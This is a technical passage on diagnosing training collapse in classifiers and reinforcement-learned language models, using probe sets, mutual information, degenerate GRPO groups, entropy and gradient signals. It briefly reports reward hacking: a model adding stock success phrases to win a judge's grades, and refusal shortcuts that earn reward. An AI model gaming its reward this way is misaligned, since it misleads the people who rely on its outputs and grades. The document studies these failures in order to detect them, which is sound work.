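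It also helps to include some pairs that have the same correct output and differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the hospital's logo on the scan. If the model's output changes within such a pair, the model is responding to that detail.

The probe set has to run often at the start of training. The models that Che and colleagues trained with a penalty for wrong answers collapsed within ten steps, so a check every 100 steps would have found only the collapsed model. The researchers report measurements at steps 10, 13, 631, 6,310 and 7,943, among others. These fit a schedule of ten checks, evenly spaced on a log scale, for each tenfold increase in steps. This schedule covers 8,000 steps with no more than 40 checks.

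This schedule leaves long gaps between checks late in training. For example, it runs no checks between steps 5,012 and 6,310, and the slide-making agent went from completing nearly all its presentations to none in 100 steps. A safer schedule runs the measures that need little compute at every step for the first 20 steps or so, then widens the gaps to a fixed maximum of perhaps 50 steps. Any change to the reward, the data or the learning rate is a reason to return to frequent checks.

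Frequent checks are practical if the model doesn't have to write full replies. Che and colleagues' answer-or-refuse symbol took only one pass through the model per question. Exact probabilities also show changes too small to see in sampled replies. If the probability of answering falls from 99.9% to 98%, the expected number of refusals on 50 questions rises only from 0.05 to 1.

### Counting outputs

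The easiest measure is to count how often each output occurs on the probe set. One can count text replies by type or first few words, and agent outputs by action. Such a count would have exposed the slide-making agent's repeated status checks.

Counting how often a model gives each output can't distinguish an informed model from one that labels inputs at random in the right proportions, but counting separately for each true class can. A model that ignores its input gives each output equally often in every class, on average. In disease screening, for example, it flags the same share of ill patients (its recall) as of healthy ones. The expected gap between those two rates is therefore zero, whether the outputs are constant or random. With 100 cases per class, random outputs can produce gaps of up to about 14 points by chance.

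The same subtraction is useful for refusals. In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, refusals of political manipulation rose by 76 points and refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose by 72, so the gap between them, which measures discrimination, widened by only 4 points.

Class counts still miss a model whose scores are informative but all fall on the same side of the cut-off.

### The spread of scores

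The standard deviation of the scores across the probe set is zero when every input gets the same score. For rare classes, the spread of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a better measure than the spread of the probabilities. Scores of 0.1% and 2% differ by 3.0 in log-odds, while scores of 45% and 46.9%, which are also 1.9 percentage points apart, differ by less than 0.1.

Some of the spread in outputs can come from randomness inside the network. Dropout, for instance, switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same input can get two different scores. Running the probe set twice and comparing each input's two scores measures this noise. Only spread well above the noise counts as evidence that the outputs depend on the inputs.

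Scores can be spread out for reasons unrelated to the classes, such as document length. The ROC area on the same probe set measures how well the scores separate the classes. Raising the rare class's share of the probe set doesn't change the expected ROC area.

### Shuffling and blanking inputs

A shuffling test shuffles the inputs among the cases, leaves the labels in place and recomputes the score. If the model's output is constant, the score does not change.

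The competent classifier from the earlier example has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. On a probe set with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, shuffling the inputs lowers its accuracy from 92.5% to 50%. At the original base rate of 1%, shuffling lowers it only from 95.0% to 93.3%, because most patients receive inputs from someone with the same label. The test therefore needs the enriched probe set.

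Shuffling only part of the input can expose a model that uses the wrong part. In Sahasrabudhe's lookup task, the model on the plateau responded to the string but ignored the selector that determined the right answer. Shuffling whole inputs would have raised its loss, as it would for a working model, but shuffling only the selectors would have left the loss unchanged. For a medical classifier, the equivalent test swaps scans between patients and leaves their ages and hospitals in place. Partial shuffling can create combinations that never occur in practice, so a changed output is less informative than an unchanged one.

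Blanking replaces the input with zeros, a grey image or an empty prompt. One can then compare the model's default output with its outputs for real inputs. But a model might give the same answer to every real input and a different one to a blank input because the blank is unfamiliar. Shuffling whole inputs avoids this problem because every input is real.

Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) recommends training a second network on blank inputs and checking that it does worse than the one trained on real data. From blank inputs alone, the second network can do no better than the best constant output, whose score one can calculate without training anything. Training it is still a useful test of the code, because if it beats that score, information about the labels must be reaching it some other way.

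### Mutual information for a classifier

Mutual information measures how much knowing the output tells one about which input produced it. For a classifier that gives input i the probabilities pᵢ, the formula, as *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) gives it, is

I = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ),

where H is entropy and p̄ is the average of the N predictions. The result is high when the classifier is confident about individual inputs but gives different answers to different ones.

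The table applies the formula to three classifiers that all give illness an average probability of 10%. Entropies are in nats.

| Probability of illness | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 42% for a fifth of patients, 2% for the rest | 0.325 | 0.214 | 0.111 |
| 100% for a tenth of patients, 0% for the rest | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

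With a 50% cut-off, the classifiers in the top two rows both label everyone negative, so they can be distinguished by mutual information, which is calculated from the probabilities, but not by counts of their decisions.

The formula doesn't include the labels, so mutual information can be high even when the outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose the fifth of patients who get a forecast of 42% were all scanned on a particular machine and are no more likely to be ill than anyone else. Mutual information is still 0.111 nats, but the cross-entropy is 0.443 nats, worse than the constant forecast's 0.325.

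If the probabilities are correct for each group, the cross-entropy is 0.214, which is lower than the constant output's by exactly the mutual information. Comparing this reduction with the mutual information is therefore a useful check, but it requires data with the original base rates, because a calibrated model will look miscalibrated on an enriched probe set. If the mutual information is much larger than the reduction, the outputs vary more than the evidence justifies.

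Overconfidence can cause the same mismatch. Researchers also use mutual information as a training objective for sorting unlabelled data into groups. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) notes that pushing the average entropy of the predictions too low makes them overconfident. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) adds that the objective favours groups of equal size, even when inputs in different groups are similar.

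The next table compares four classifiers on 100 matched pairs, each with one ill and one healthy patient scanned on the same machine. Two machines each scanned half the pairs, and the scanner-based classifier flags everyone scanned on one of them. The scanner-based and competent classifiers give only probabilities of 0 or 1, and the competent classifier's errors are independent.

| Classifier | Share flagged | Recall, ill / healthy | Pairs fully correct | Mutual information |
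|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0% | 0% / 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% / 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Scanner-based | 50% | 50% / 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Competent | 47.5% | 90% / 95% | 85.5% | 0.692 |

Mutual information is highest for the scanner-based classifier, even though that classifier is useless. The matched pairs reveal the problem because the classifier always gives both patients in a pair the same label.

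### Networks that output vectors

Some networks output a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the input for later use. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained one such network, SimSiam, on unlabelled images. SimSiam processes two randomly altered versions of each image, and training makes the resulting vectors point in the same direction. The network could do this perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image.

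To monitor SimSiam for collapse, Chen and He divided each output vector by its length, took the standard deviation of each of the d components across images, and averaged the results. This average is zero if the output is constant and about 1/√d if the vectors point evenly in all directions, because a vector of d independent standard normal components has a length of about √d. SimSiam's vectors have 2,048 components, so a healthy value is about 0.022.

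SimSiam avoids collapse mainly through a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two vectors as a fixed target and adjusts the network only through the other. With the stop-gradient, the monitor stayed near 1/√d, and a simple classifier using the trained network's outputs was 67.7% accurate at sorting images into 1,000 classes. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1, the monitor fell to zero, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than random guessing.

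Accuracy alone would not have identified the cause. Chen and He point out that a run whose loss diverges can also end at chance accuracy. In another variant, they froze one small component at its random starting values, and accuracy was only 1.5%. The loss stayed high, so the model had failed to converge rather than collapsed.

The monitor can also miss a near-collapse. If a network produced one vector in a random direction for half the images and its exact opposite for the other half, the average standard deviation would be about 0.8/√d, or 0.018, which looks close to healthy on a chart. Computing the similarity between the vectors for different probe inputs would reveal the problem, since every pair would be either identical or exactly opposite.

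The length of the average output vector is a related measure. If every output vector has length 1, the squared length of the average plus the variances of the d numbers equals 1, so an average vector of length 1 means the output is constant. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) tracked the average vector, without rescaling the outputs, in DINO, a method that trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. When the researchers removed centering, the step that subtracts the average from the copy's outputs, the average vector grew rapidly and the network collapsed.

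DINO turns its outputs into probabilities over K categories, which can collapse in two ways. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that without centering, one category dominated and the entropy fell to 0. Without sharpening, which makes the teacher network's predictions more confident, the output became uniform and the entropy rose to log K. An alarm for low entropy would therefore miss the second kind of collapse, whereas the mutual information between inputs and outputs is zero in both.

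The 2021 paper instead monitors the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs, which fell to zero in both collapses. *Panda* (2025), which applies this kind of self-distillation to data from particle-physics detectors, notes that the gradients then vanish. In principle, the divergence would also be zero if a network matched its copy perfectly while responding to every input, so the divergence is best read alongside the spread across inputs.

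### Scoring text against every prompt

Text has too many possible outputs to average their probabilities directly. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) developed a way around this in *RAGEN-2* for language-model agents that write out their reasoning before acting. Many practitioners monitor the entropy of this reasoning during reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues found that entropy can stay high while the reasoning stops depending on the prompt, a failure they call template collapse.

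Let X be everything the model has read before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it then writes. Their analysis starts from a standard identity,

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X).

The total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), is its dependence on the prompt, I(X;Z), plus its variety when the prompt stays the same, H(Z | X). The usual entropy measures track only H(Z | X). If a chatbot answers every request with one of fifty equally likely refusals, H(Z) and H(Z | X) are both ln 50, or 3.9 nats, so I(X;Z) is zero.

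The two parts can each be high or low, which gives four regimes.

| Regime | Variety for one prompt | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High |
| Template collapse | High | Low |
| Compressed reasoning | Low | High |
| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low |

Compressed reasoning varies little between attempts but still fits the prompt, so low entropy is not necessarily a fault.

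To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, Wang and colleagues take a batch of P prompts with several reasoning traces for each. They compute the model's probability for each trace given each prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that are most probable under the prompt that produced them. If the reasoning is a template, each trace is equally probable under every prompt, and the accuracy is about 1/P. That is 1.56% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for the eight prompts per batch in their main experiments.

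They also use a continuous estimate. For each trace, it is

(1/length) · [log p(Z | true prompt) − log of the average of p(Z | prompt) over the batch].

The average of this over the traces is close to zero under template collapse. The part in brackets can't exceed log P, because the true prompt is one of the P in the average. With eight prompts the limit is 2.1 nats per trace, so reasoning that is just specific enough to pick out the right prompt from eight already gets nearly the maximum. A larger batch makes the test harder. Because the estimate is divided by length, shorter traces can also raise it without depending any more on the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe these numbers as proxies for mutual information, not exact values.

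The method needs no second model. It does take some computing, since scoring 128 traces against eight prompts means 1,024 calculations instead of 128.

In the main experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned tasks that included Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice to a goal) and mathematics problems. Without intervention, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, one version of the continuous estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

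A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and part of it may come from a filter that varied in strength across the runs and tends to raise both the estimate and task success. Still, entropy would have been a worse guide. So would a check on the output's format, because the format stayed almost perfectly valid in some runs whose reasoning barely depended on the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also treat shrinking reasoning as a sign of template collapse, because reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs where they examined its length. But in one of those runs the filter kept retrieval accuracy high, so shorter reasoning alone is weak evidence of collapse.

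### Why reasoning becomes a template

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. They prove that the reward gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the square root of the variance of its rewards across attempts. In a degenerate group, that variance is zero. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the rewards, so on low-variance prompts they can make up most of the update. Both terms push on the reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt is, and Wang and colleagues argue that this gradually erases the differences between prompts.

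One experiment tested the role of reward variance by training four models on Sokoban. At each step, the prompts were ranked by reward variance, and each model learned from only one quarter of the ranking.

| Prompts used | Task success | Mutual-information estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
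| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

This is good evidence that low-variance prompts harm training, but weaker evidence that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus cause the harm, because such prompts also carry less information about the task, and sampling noise can dominate what remains. When the researchers varied the strength of the penalty and the bonus, entropy changed more than the mutual-information estimate, which is hard to explain if those terms are the main cause.

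There is another reason to doubt that the KL penalty is the cause. Wang and colleagues prove that a model close enough to its starting point in KL keeps a similar level of mutual information, so the penalty should help preserve whatever dependence on the prompt the starting model had. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause because it raises H(Z | X) directly, and by the identity above, I(X;Z) falls whenever H(Z | X) rises by more than H(Z).

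### The reward-variance filter and its limits

The proposed fix is a filter that skips prompts the model learns little from. At each step, it ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the fewest that together account for at least 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the total is 16 and the target is 14.4, so the filter keeps the three highest. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

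With PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that predates GRPO, the filter raised the 3-billion-parameter model's peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. Results on two mathematics tasks hardly changed. With GRPO, the filter helped on Sokoban but lowered success on FrozenLake by 3 points. In a separate test, training steps took 26–41% less time with the filter because fewer attempts were used in the update.

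The filter needs prompts that differ clearly in reward variance. In two Sokoban set-ups where it helped, the standard deviation of the variances was 1.16 and 1.29 times their mean. In a FrozenLake set-up where it lowered success by 5 points, the ratio was 0.33, so the filter was discarding prompts almost arbitrarily. One batch is enough to compute this ratio before training, though three set-ups are too few to establish a cut-off. Random rewards also make the filter less reliable, because luck raises the variance as much as skill does. In FrozenLake, the filter's advantage disappeared when the ice was 80–100% random.

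Like discarding degenerate groups, the filter can't rescue a policy that has already collapsed completely, because every prompt then has zero variance.

Wang and colleagues' own results show that a high mutual-information estimate doesn't guarantee a good model. The table compares four ways of choosing which Sokoban prompts to train on.

| Prompts kept | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy at the peak | Success ever below 1% |
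|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Those with 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% | No |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | No |
| Chosen by reasoning length | 16% | 91% | Yes |

The run with the highest retrieval accuracy was the least successful of the four, and the one with the lowest was the most successful. In another experiment, keeping every prompt but only its best and worst attempts raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. With the same model and 90% setting, the filter's peak success on Sokoban ranged from 23.6% to 38% across experiments, so small differences between runs are weak evidence.

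Retrieval accuracy can be high even when a model follows a template, because restating the puzzle at the start is enough to identify the prompt. A refusal that names the request has the same effect. The estimate also covers only the reasoning, so an agent could reason differently about every situation and still take the same action each time. Scoring the actions or final answers in the same way, after removing any text copied from the prompt, would address both problems.

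## Reading reward, entropy and gradient signals in reinforcement learning

A probe set directly measures whether outputs depend on inputs, but someone has to build and run it. A reinforcement-learning run also produces several curves with almost no extra work, and some of them change early in a collapse. Each of these changes can also occur in a healthy run, so the curves are most useful when read together.

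### Mean reward

People watch mean reward more than any other curve, but it can rise throughout a collapse, as it did for the abstaining models and the slide-making agent. It falls if a policy settles on an output that scores badly. As with the loss, drawing a line on the chart at each constant output's score makes a plateau there easy to spot. A plateau at one of these lines is a reason to read the outputs.

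When a language model grades the answers, reward can also rise without any improvement. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model trained to predict what a computer system returns after an action. The model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grades but did not make its predictions more accurate. Such phrases fit almost any input, so they are a small constant output inside a longer answer. The team responded partly by basing a tenth of the reward on a program that checks whether the prediction is right or wrong.

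### How often a group gives no signal

GRPO learns from reward only when answers to the same prompt earn different rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets a prompt right with probability p. If it samples G answers independently, they are all right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of a degenerate group is

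p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With a success rate of 0.95, the chance that a group of eight answers is all right or all wrong is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or about 66%. With a success rate of 0.02, it is 0.02⁸ + 0.98⁸, or about 85%. With a success rate of one half, it is under 1%. Because models that almost always succeed and models that almost always fail both produce mostly degenerate groups, it helps to log the all-right and all-wrong groups separately.

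A degenerate group gives no reward gradient, but the KL anchor still acts because no advantage multiplies it. As Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, write out, all that remains of the objective for that prompt is

−β · KL(π‖π_ref),

which is highest when the policy matches the reference model. With an anchor, degenerate groups therefore pull the policy back towards its starting point. Hu and colleagues trained an agent that operates phone apps, and the share of its advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% during training.

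In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) set the formula equal to one half to find the success rate below which most groups are degenerate.

| Answers per prompt | Most groups are degenerate below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% |
| 8 | 8.3% |
| 16 | 4.2% |
| 32 | 2.1% |

Most groups of G answers are degenerate when the success rate is below roughly 0.69/G. By symmetry, most groups of eight are also degenerate above a success rate of 91.7%. Larger groups can help when the success rate is low. At a success rate of 2%, going from eight answers to 32 cuts the degenerate share from 85% to 52%, but requires four times as much sampling. At a success rate of 0.01%, getting the degenerate share below half would take about 6,900 answers per prompt.

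Aphale and Liu tested the threshold on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then ran GRPO with groups of eight and no KL anchor. The version with the most fine-tuning started with the highest success rate, 18.7%, but did worst in reinforcement learning. In one run, its success rate fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started at 35–41% and improved slightly during reinforcement learning at every amount of fine-tuning tested.

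These results fit the threshold, but degenerate groups are a better explanation for a run getting stuck than for its decline. A lack of reward gradient should leave a policy roughly where it is, yet the Qwen model's success rate had more than halved before it reached 8.3%.

### Why the formula underestimates

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so putting a model's average success rate into it underestimates the share of degenerate groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. About a quarter of the answers earned the reward. With that average, the formula gives a degenerate share of 9–10%, but the measured share was 65–67%.

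Differences in difficulty between prompts could account for much of the gap. If a model always solved a quarter of its prompts and never solved the rest, its average would be 25% and every group would be degenerate. Xin also found that the grading programs' errors clustered within groups. This could also widen the gap, but Xin did not separate the two effects. Aphale and Liu's estimate that 85% of groups were degenerate at the low point of their run has the same problem, because they calculated it from an average success rate, so the true share was probably higher.

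Counting degenerate groups is therefore better than estimating their number. A high count at the start doesn't indicate a collapse, since Xin only sampled from the model and did no training. A rise from the starting level is more informative.

### The advantage collapse rate

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned this count into a metric, the advantage collapse rate, which is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.000001. GRPO already computes the standard deviations, so the metric adds almost no computation. "Collapse" here means that the advantages have all become zero, and the model's outputs may still depend on its inputs when this happens.

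To find out whether the rate predicts anything, He and colleagues compared 245 training set-ups, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. They averaged the rate over the first 100 steps and compared it with final accuracy on a mathematics test. The correlation was −0.785, and the best-fitting line was

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate.

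A run with an early rate of 0.2 would be expected to reach a final accuracy of about 45%, and one with a rate of 0.7 about 31%. The early rate accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. However, small models fail more often and finish with lower accuracy, so model size could produce much of this correlation. The result supports using the rate to compare set-ups, but it is weaker evidence that a rise within one run predicts trouble.

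The metric can also mislead when rewards are graded. If a judge gives seven answers 0.80 and one 0.81, the standard deviation is far above the cut-off, so the group counts as healthy. GRPO then gives the 0.81 answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as for a lone answer among seven abstentions, even if the 0.01 difference is noise. Logging the raw spread of rewards reveals such groups.

He and colleagues propose AVSPO, which adds made-up rewards to degenerate groups when the collapse rate passes a threshold that starts at 0.5 and adapts during training. The made-up rewards affect only the mean and standard deviation. Each degenerate group gets G times the square root of the collapse rate, rounded up. For example, if 9 of 16 groups are degenerate and each group has eight answers, the collapse rate is 0.5625 and each degenerate group gets six extra rewards. If all of a group's answers are correct,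 the extra rewards are 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 1/7. The mean drops from 1 to 0.79, and each real answer gets an advantage of +0.73. If all the answers are wrong, the extra rewards are small positive numbers and each real answer gets an advantage of −0.73.

| Qwen2.5 model | Collapse rate, GRPO | Collapse rate, AVSPO | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, AVSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
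| 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.18 | 11.1% | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| Math-1.5B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 29.0% | 33.5% | 39.6% |
| 3B | 0.37 | 0.14 | 22.3% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| 3B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.13 | 37.1% | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| Math-7B | 0.33 | 0.14 | 40.8% | 42.2% | 45.9% |
| 14B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 48.6% | 49.9% | 54.5% |

AVSPO beat GRPO by 3.7 to 6.1 points in average accuracy over seven benchmarks, and repeated runs on four of the models confirmed gains on two of the benchmarks. AVSPO also raised a programming model's score from 83.7% to 86.7%. But on GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems, five of the six models did worse after AVSPO than before any training. The 14B model's score fell from 89.2% to 77.4% with AVSPO and to 71.8% with GRPO.

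He and colleagues also compared AVSPO with discarding degenerate groups. On the Math-7B model, GRPO reached 65.0% on the MATH benchmark, discarding reached 67.1%, and discarding with resampling reached 68.3% but used 1.8 times as much compute for sampling. AVSPO reached 74.1% with no extra compute.

The accuracy figures are better evidence for AVSPO than the fall in the collapse rate, which is harder to interpret. When every answer in a group is correct, AVSPO makes those answers more likely, which should produce more all-correct groups. Yet when the researchers applied it only to such groups, the share of all-correct groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%.

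AVSPO could make a collapsed model worse. It gives every answer in a degenerate group the same advantage, so it cannot favour the better ones. If refusing earns the full reward on every prompt, AVSPO treats every answer in each group as correct and pushes the model further towards refusing. He and colleagues tested it only on tasks where a program could check the answer, and such a shortcut is less likely to earn reward on those tasks.

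### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. For the next token v, it is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v).

Training runs usually log an average of this over many positions. It is zero when the model is certain of every token.

Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, because a competent model's common answers tend to be its better ones and training makes them more common. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its entropy is 0.325 nats. Training the common answer up to 95% lowers entropy to 0.199, while training the rare answer up to 20% raises it to 0.500.

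In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues argue that losing entropy limits further learning. According to Aphale and Liu's summary of the paper, a model's initial entropy determines how far reinforcement learning can improve it, and a method called Clip-Cov counters the loss of entropy during training.

Aphale and Liu used entropy as a warning sign in their programming models. They flagged a model if its entropy was below 0.18 nats before reinforcement learning or fell by more than half between steps 10 and 150. The entropy figures below come from one set of runs. The last column gives the highest share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, averaged over three sets of runs.

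| Passes of fine-tuning | Entropy before (nats) | Entropy lost by step 150 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | 48.1% |

Both tests flag the worst model, but neither flags the second worst, which had 3.8 passes. The cut-offs were chosen from these runs, so another model would need its own cut-offs.

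Falling entropy can be a sign of healthy specialisation. The model with one pass of fine-tuning lost 37% of its entropy by step 400, while its results improved. Many mathematics questions have a single right answer, and a model that always gives it has little uncertainty.

High entropy does not rule out collapse either, as template collapse in the RAGEN-2 experiments showed. Aphale and Liu tried to restore entropy in their most fine-tuned model with label smoothing, which spreads some of the target probability evenly over all tokens. The model's success rate before reinforcement learning rose to 60%, the highest of any version, but its best result afterwards was 21.4%, the lowest. This was a single run, but it counts against the success-rate threshold as well as entropy, because 60% is far above 8.3%.

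Sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampled answers are, can mislead in the same way. When He and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, the collapse rate fell from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy was highest at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5.

### Response length and a refusal audit

Response length often drops when a model learns to give a stock refusal, as happened in the early safety-training runs that used only harmful prompts. It also drops when a model stops padding its answers. Checking length together with reward helps identify the cause, because a refusal shortcut should produce replies that are very short and highly rewarded.

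Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* on an agent trained to withhold selected facts even when it could look them up. For questions about those facts, a language-model judge gave +1 for a safe refusal and −2 for revealing the answer. For other questions, it gave +1 for a correct, helpful answer and −1 for an unnecessary refusal. If the two kinds of question are equally common, refusing everything gives an average reward of 0.

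The run had 128 steps, with a mean reward of −0.65 over the first ten and −0.43 over the last ten. The mean reward reached the maximum of +1 in 14 steps, none of which had a response shorter than 15 tokens. The researchers conclude that the run neither settled at the maximum reward nor used the ultra-short refusal loophole. They add that the audit "cannot exclude every form of reward hacking", meaning earning reward without doing the task as intended.

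A stock refusal of 20 tokens would pass this check. Even "I do not know", which is about five tokens long, could pass if the length count includes a tool call or averages over several replies and so exceeds 15. Each step used one prompt and four samples, so a mean of +1 implies that all four earned the maximum. Those 14 groups were degenerate and gave no reward gradient, which makes them a poor place to look for a shortcut the model is still learning. Checking every sample, with separate counts for questions the model should answer, would catch more.

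Other tests give better evidence that the agent had not learned to refuse everything. On 40 tasks with unfamiliar tools, it scored 87.5%, down from 92.5% before this stage of training. Its score on facts related to the withheld ones also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8, but a model that refused everything would have scored close to zero on both tests.

### Distance from the starting model

A model's KL divergence from its starting model can grow less when it collapses than when it learns. In the abstention example, going from answering 90% of questions to answering none added 2.3 nats, while a model that improves its solutions by shifting each of 500 tokens by 0.01 nats diverges by 5 nats. Chen and colleagues report an average divergence of about 0.50 for their run, which could result from either learning or a shortcut.

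A change in the divergence's direction is more informative. If it falls back towards zero while most groups are degenerate, the anchor is probably undoing what the model learned.

### Gradient norms

The gradient norm is the length of the update direction, before the optimiser turns it into a step. Aphale and Liu derived a limit on it for advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. For one prompt, the average squared norm of the reward gradient is at most

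B² · p(1 − p) · (G − 1)/G,

where B is the largest possible length of ∇ log π for an answer. With groups of eight, the factor multiplying B² is 0.219 at a success rate of one half and 0.017 at 2%, about 13 times smaller.

Standard GRPO behaves differently because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. He and colleagues show that a group's squared advantages add up to Gσ²/(σ + ε)², where G is the group size, σ is that standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This sum is close to G for almost any mixed group and exactly zero for a degenerate one. In small batches, a growing share of degenerate groups should therefore produce more steps with almost no reward gradient, with occasional steps of normal size between them. Averaging over many steps can hide this pattern.

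A small gradient norm can also mean that training has converged, or that the gradients from different prompts cancel out. Logging the reward and KL gradients separately shows whether the reward still contributes to the update. The norm should be measured before gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set norm and so hides large spikes.

### Signal patterns and their likely readings

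| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, most groups become all-right, and outputs differ between prompts | The model has mastered its training prompts | Success on harder prompts |
| Reward levels off at a constant output's score and degenerate groups increase | Collapse to an output that the reward favours | Replies to very different prompts, side by side |
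| Reward stays low and most groups are all-wrong | Prompts that are too hard, or collapse to a wrong answer | Whether the wrong answers differ between prompts |
| Entropy falls while held-out success rises | Healthy specialisation | Whether confident answers still fit their prompts |
| Entropy stays high while success falls | Varied wording that no longer depends on the prompt | How well each reply identifies its prompt |
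| Replies get shorter while reward rises | Less padding, or a stock refusal | Length and reward for each sample, by type of prompt |
| A judge's grades rise but an independent score does not | The model is exploiting the judge | Phrases that recur across unrelated replies |
| KL falls towards zero and most groups are degenerate | The anchor is pulling the model back to its start | Reward and KL gradients separately |
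| The reward gradient is near zero and reward is well below a competent policy's | The run is stuck | Shares of all-right, all-wrong and all-abstaining groups |

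## Finding the cause of a collapse and choosing the repair

A constant output can have several causes, and a repair for one can be useless or harmful for another. For example, more training ends a normal early plateau, but it makes the model abstain more if the reward favours abstaining. The table lists six causes with the test results typical of each.

| Cause | Typical test results | Repair |
|---|---|---|
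| Normal early phase | Loss equals the best constant's, and the model can fit a small batch | Wait |
| Fault in data or code | The model can't fit a small batch, or it fits the training data but does worse than the constant on new data | Fix the fault and restart |
| Stuck optimiser | Some seeds learn and others stay at the constant | Change the optimiser settings and restart |
| Badly placed threshold | Decisions are constant, but scores separate the classes | Move the threshold |
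| Reward that favours the constant | The constant earns more than the starting model, and forced answers are still good | Change the reward and roll back |
| Constant is best | No method with the same inputs beats it | Keep the constant or collect better inputs |

### Tests that need no training

Comparing the model's loss with that of the best constant output rules out the most causes for the least work. Both losses must cover the same examples and use the same class weights, with dropout switched off. If they are about equal, the model has learned the base rates and little else. A model loss well above the constant's usually means a fault or a learning rate that is too high. With a base rate of 1%, the best constant's loss is 0.056 nats, so a loss stuck at 0.693 suggests the model still outputs 0.5 and training has not even moved the output bias.

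If the loss is well below that of a constant output, the model is using its inputs. If its decisions are still all the same, the threshold is probably in the wrong place. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest tests this. If the scores are informative, recall on the rare class will rise faster than the false-alarm rate.

For chatbots and agents, the equivalent test is to force an answer. A tester can write the opening words of a chatbot's answer and let the model continue, or block an agent's null action during the test. If the forced answers are good, the model can still answer well and training has only changed how often it does, so the reward is the likely cause. Che and colleagues' abstaining models passed this test.

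If the forced answers are poor, the next step is to run the same test on the starting model. If it does well, training has damaged the ability, and the repair has to begin from an earlier checkpoint. If it does equally badly, abstaining may be the best the model can do.

### Fitting one small batch

Karpathy's recipe for training networks includes checking that a network can memorise a handful of examples. For the disease classifier, this could mean training on ten ill and ten healthy patients for a few hundred steps, with dropout, data augmentation and weight decay switched off. The best constant output has a loss of 0.693 nats on this batch, and a working network should get close to zero.

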